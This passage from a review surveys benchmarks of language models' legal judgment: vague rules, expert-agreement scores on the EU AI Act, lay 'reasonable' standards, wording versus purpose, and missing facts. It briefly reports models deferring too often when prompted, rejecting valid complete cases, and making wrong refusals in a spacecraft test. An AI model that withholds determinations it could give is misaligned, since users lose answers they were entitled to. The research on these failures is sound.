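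Sets like these could also test Yang and colleagues' explanation for the low judgment scores in POLIS-Bench, which is that boundaries make judgment hard. Half of the sets would compare 499 customers with 500, and the other half would compare 5 with 50,000 under the same rule. If the explanation is right, models should do clearly worse on the first half.

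## Vague standards and missing facts

Pairs of cases such as 499 and 500 customers work as a test because the rule gives each case a definite answer. Many boundaries are less clear. *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) gives the example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart distinguished a core of settled meaning from a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Logic alone can't settle the debatable cases, because someone must first decide whether the thing counts as a vehicle.

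A stricter definition just moves that decision. Suppose a judge defines a vehicle as anything that normally travels on land, can carry a person and propels itself. As Hart points out, this would ban an electric toy car and allow bicycles, whether or not that makes sense for a park.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, thought that even the core was open to doubt. He imagined a group that wants to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but according to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Fuller held that nobody could tell whether the rule applied without knowing its purpose.

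### Three outcomes that yes/no scoring merges

A model that has found and understood the right clause may still face a disputed boundary or a missing fact. Suppose that the invented breach rule defines an incident as a "serious" loss of control over customer data. In each of these cases, 500 customers are affected, the company reports after 73 hours, and a model calls it compliant:

| Case | Right verdict | What the model did |
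|---|---|---|
| An intruder publishes unencrypted data | non-compliant | gave a wrong verdict |
| An employee reads unencrypted records out of curiosity and tells nobody | disputed | gave a defensible verdict |
| An intruder copies encrypted data, and nobody knows whether the key is safe | undetermined | gave a verdict too early |

A benchmark that allows only "compliant" and "non-compliant" has to label the last two rows one or the other. Labeling them "non-compliant" counts all three answers as the same error, while labeling them "compliant" gives the model credit for a guess about the answer key.

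Finding out what happened to the key would settle the third case. More information may not settle the second, because lawyers who know everything about the employee may still disagree about whether the incident was serious.

### Experts on the EU's AI Act

Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, first released in October 2025, had legal experts judge whether AI systems comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies rarely publish the documentation that such a judgment requires, so the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini invent it in three steps:

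1. It described fictional systems for eight high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and exam supervision.
2. For each system and one of five articles of the Act, it planned whether and how the system would break the article. The articles cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security.
3. It wrote an excerpt of technical documentation to match the plan.

The researchers steered a third of the 120 excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards violations. Three of six legal experts (law students, graduates and qualified lawyers) read each excerpt and rated the probability of compliance from 1, very low, to 5, very high. The researchers used these ratings as the answer key instead of their original plans.

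The experts' agreement scored 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Two experts, one unusually strict and one unusually lenient, caused much of the disagreement, and without them the figure would be 0.786. In the most disputed case, about risk management for a credit-scoring system, the three scores were 1, 5 and 5.

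Ten models then rated the same excerpts, and the researchers compared their ratings with the median of the three experts. These are five of the models:

| Model | Agreement with the median expert (1 is perfect) | Average distance, in points | Average lean, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.45 | −0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.56 | +0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
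| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.78 | +0.74 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the experts' median on all but 7 excerpts. This isn't comparable to the experts' seemingly lower agreement with each other, because a median of three opinions is more stable than a single one.

A rough calculation allows a comparison between Gemini and a fourth expert. If the correlation between any two experts is r = 0.651, the average of three experts has a reliability of 3r/(1 + 2r) ≈ 0.85. A fourth expert's ratings would correlate with that average at √(0.651 × 0.85) ≈ 0.74. A model that always gave the consensus of a very large panel would reach √0.85 ≈ 0.92. Gemini's rank correlation with the median was 0.856, so it probably matched the panel better than another expert would have. A model that scored well above 0.92 would mostly be matching the quirks of these particular experts.

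Accuracy here therefore means agreement with a panel, and the panel could be wrong. When the researchers wrote, no court had interpreted the Act, and the technical standards meant to spell out its duties were still being prepared. In the credit-scoring case, the median is 5, so a model that answered 1 would be four points off even though one expert agreed with it. Scoring the excerpts on which the experts agreed separately from the rest would show how many of a model's errors occur where the experts disagreed.

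The ratings also don't separate a disputed boundary from a missing fact. An expert might give a 3 because the law is unclear or because the documentation leaves something out, and 65 of the 360 ratings were 3s.

A consistent bias in one direction is easier to call an error than a single disagreement with experts. o3 mini rated compliance higher than the median expert did on 54.2% of excerpts and lower on only 1.7%, so it would approve many doubtful systems. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh and critical reduced its bias but worsened its results on the other measures.

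Models, like lawyers, disagree about how to apply vague rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five models judge compliance with 56 rules for AI behaviour. On one of the vaguest rules, which calls for a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", the models disagreed in more than 85% of scenarios.

### What people call reasonable

"Reasonable" is probably the law's most common vague standard. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people for numbers in 25 situations, such as how many weeks late a building project can reasonably be. About half of the people gave a reasonable amount and the rest gave an ideal one. Each model answered each question 20 times, without reasoning first. None of the questions has a correct answer, so the study compares the spread of answers instead of scoring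 them.

The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers. The two distributions differed detectably on 23 of the 25 questions, but the difference was large on only four. With hundreds of answers on each side, even small differences are detectable. No test found a difference on the questions about building delays and about how many inappropriate comments a co-worker can make before someone should report them.

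Some of the differences favoured governments and companies:

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

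Political lean is one possible explanation. Another is that the models may have recalled the statute where people gave their own opinion, since US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home, the models nearly always answered 24 hours, the legal minimum in several US states. Patel and colleagues observe that models sometimes treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule. In an actual dispute, a tenant with a newborn baby might need more than 24 hours' notice, and a landlord might need to enter sooner if a pipe has burst.

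The models' answers were also more uniform than people's on most questions. At least half of the models put the price of a demonstration permit at exactly $50, while people's answers typically differed from their median by $75. Immigration detention was an exception, with the models' answers typically differing from their median by 60 days and people's by only 8. Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents.

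Matching ordinary people is not always the right goal. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three published studies of lay judgment using language models and found that the models reproduced patterns that contradict legal textbooks. For example, they judged hidden fees to be more enforceable than fair, as lay people do. Such judgments would count as correct on a benchmark based on a survey of lay people, but some might count as wrong if the answer key came from lawyers.

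### When wording and purpose conflict

Fuller's truck is a case in which a rule's wording and its purpose point in opposite directions. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, a study first posted in March 2025, tested such cases on people and on 13 models. One of the rules bans shoes in an apartment in order to keep the floor clean:

| Visitor | Breaks the wording? | Defeats the purpose? |
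|---|---|---|
| Walks in with dirty boots | yes | yes |
| Walks in with brand-new shoes | yes | no |
| Walks in barefoot with very dirty feet | no | yes |
| Walks in barefoot with clean feet | no | no |

The other rules ban dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park and the shooting of wild animals. In the first experiment, 115 people and four models rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that someone had broken the rule. The researchers also wrote new, matching cases because the models may have seen the published ones in training.

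Wording and purpose both affected every model's ratings, on old and new cases alike. Wording mattered a little less in the new cases, both for people and for all four models. The researchers hadn't expected this, and the shared pattern is hard to explain by memorization.

In a second experiment with newer, smaller models, the correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was typically about 0.91. That sounds better than it is, because wording and purpose agree in half of the cases. In an earlier study that Nunes and colleagues reanalysed, breaking the wording made people who had time to think about 66 percentage points more likely to call the rule broken, and defeating the purpose about 24 points. If these effects simply add up, a program that looked only at the wording would have a correlation with people's answers of

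0.66 / √(0.66² + 0.24²) ≈ 0.94.

The separate effect of purpose is therefore better evidence that the models were doing more than matching words. In the first experiment, defeating the purpose raised their ratings by 1.7 to 3.2 points.

The models' answers varied less than people's. People's ratings of the same case had an average standard deviation of 1.16, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 for the four models, even though the researchers had adjusted the models' randomness to imitate people. Someone who repeatedly asks a model about the brand-new shoes may get nearly the same answer each time and not learn that people disagree.

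Some models also reacted to instructions that should make no difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged that someone had broken the rule in 54% of the wording-only cases when the prompt gave it four seconds to answer, and in 70% when the prompt told it to reflect for 15 seconds, although it produced a single token either way. Varying the actual amount of reasoning had less effect. Of five newer models tested at different levels of reasoning effort, including GPT-5.5, three showed no detectable change, while Claude Sonnet 5 gave the wording somewhat less weight at high effort.

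Results on insurance contracts are less favourable. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models with people on 138 questions about whether a term in a policy covers a particular thing, and concluded that general training does not prepare models for such judgments. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of this line of work, reports that the strongest models' answers correlate somewhat with people's, but that these models still sometimes give implausible yes/no answers.

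### When a needed fact is missing

Scale AI, a company that tests models, and Singapore's media and technology regulator built SG-LegalClarify to measure whether models ask for missing facts. Sehwag (2026), in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*, gives the example of someone asking what penalty they face for speeding. The answer depends on the type of vehicle, the speed and the driver's existing demerit points.

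Legal professionals wrote 1,100 questions, 760 of which leave out a fact that the answer depends on. Each of those 760 also has a complete version, for a total of 1,860 scenarios. The 19 tested models could ask a simulated user questions before answering.

Without web search, the models asked questions in only about 61% of the scenarios with missing facts, and in about 28% of the complete ones, where questions were unnecessary. On average, they asked about only 39% of the facts that the legal professionals considered relevant.

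Even when a model with web search asked about every missing fact, it reached the right conclusion in only 55.6% of runs, a wrong one in 32.1% and none in 12.3%. Some of these failures probably came from gaps in knowledge, since models with web search met only 56.5% of the criteria for stating the applicable rules.

Other tests had similar results. In *InsufficiencyBench* (2026), practising attorneys marked the missing facts in questions about US law. The typical model among the ten tested named fewer than half of these facts, and none both qualified its answers to incomplete questions and answered complete ones directly. In *LexPilot* (2026), three models answered incomplete questions about Chinese civil cases. They warned the user about missing essential details only 4% to 7% of the time and predicted a verdict 34% to 41% of the time.

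These tests mix the missing facts with the models' knowledge of the law. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, supplied the law. They wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits in Colorado and gave each system the statutes and the guide that the state's own staff use. In 56% of the questions, they withheld between one and four facts, so the right answer was "inconclusive". These are the shares of correct answers, in percent:

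| System | Complete cases | Facts missing | Complete cases, told to defer if facts are missing | Facts missing, told to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 8 | 90 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 | 90 | 15 | 88 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 30 | 68 | 90 |
| NotebookLM | 90 | 8 | not tested | not tested |

With the ordinary prompt, all four systems scored below 56% overall, which is what a program would score by always answering "inconclusive". Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

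The prompt was part of the problem because it asked for a "clear determination" and didn't mention that a case might be inconclusive. When the instructions allowed for that, all three retested models deferred far more often. But GPT-5.2 then deferred too often, and its accuracy on the complete cases fell from 85% to 68%. Similarly, in the spacecraft test, a prompt meant to reduce wrong refusals produced wrong approvals.

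More reasoning may not help. Lou and Shin cite a study in which training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they should.

Afane and colleagues got the best results by checking whether the facts suffice, as a separate task, before giving a verdict. In their system, one step lists every requirement in the guide, another marks each as met or unaddressed and quotes the facts that meet it, and a third checks whether any gap could change the outcome. The system gives a verdict only if none could. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it got 89% of the complete cases and 89% of the incomplete cases right. It hasn't been tested on real case files, where accounts conflict and facts are ambiguous as well as missing.

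In one of their cases, a worker quits after a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. The worker can get benefits if the cut was unreasonable and they objected to it, but nothing in the case indicates whether they objected. "Unreasonable" is a vague standard, but the state's guide directs staff to consider whether the employer cut everyone's pay, how the business was doing and whether colleagues accepted the cut. A model that follows the guide can therefore ask for these missing facts before judging whether the cut was reasonable.

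Models that don't ask for missing facts tend to assume them. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), the most common error by language models was to treat a legal conclusion as established when the text left it open. Two small models made a similar error in POLIS-Bench when they invented a data privacy requirement, though they added to the rule rather than the facts. Formal solvers made the opposite error, often leaving a conclusion open because nobody had written down an obvious assumption.

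The human annotators in that study also disagreed mainly about whether a text supported a conclusion or left it open. If someone reports that an intruder "got into everything", one reader will conclude that the intruder has the encryption key, while another will want to ask whether that's true. A benchmark therefore needs several reviewers for its "undetermined" cases too.
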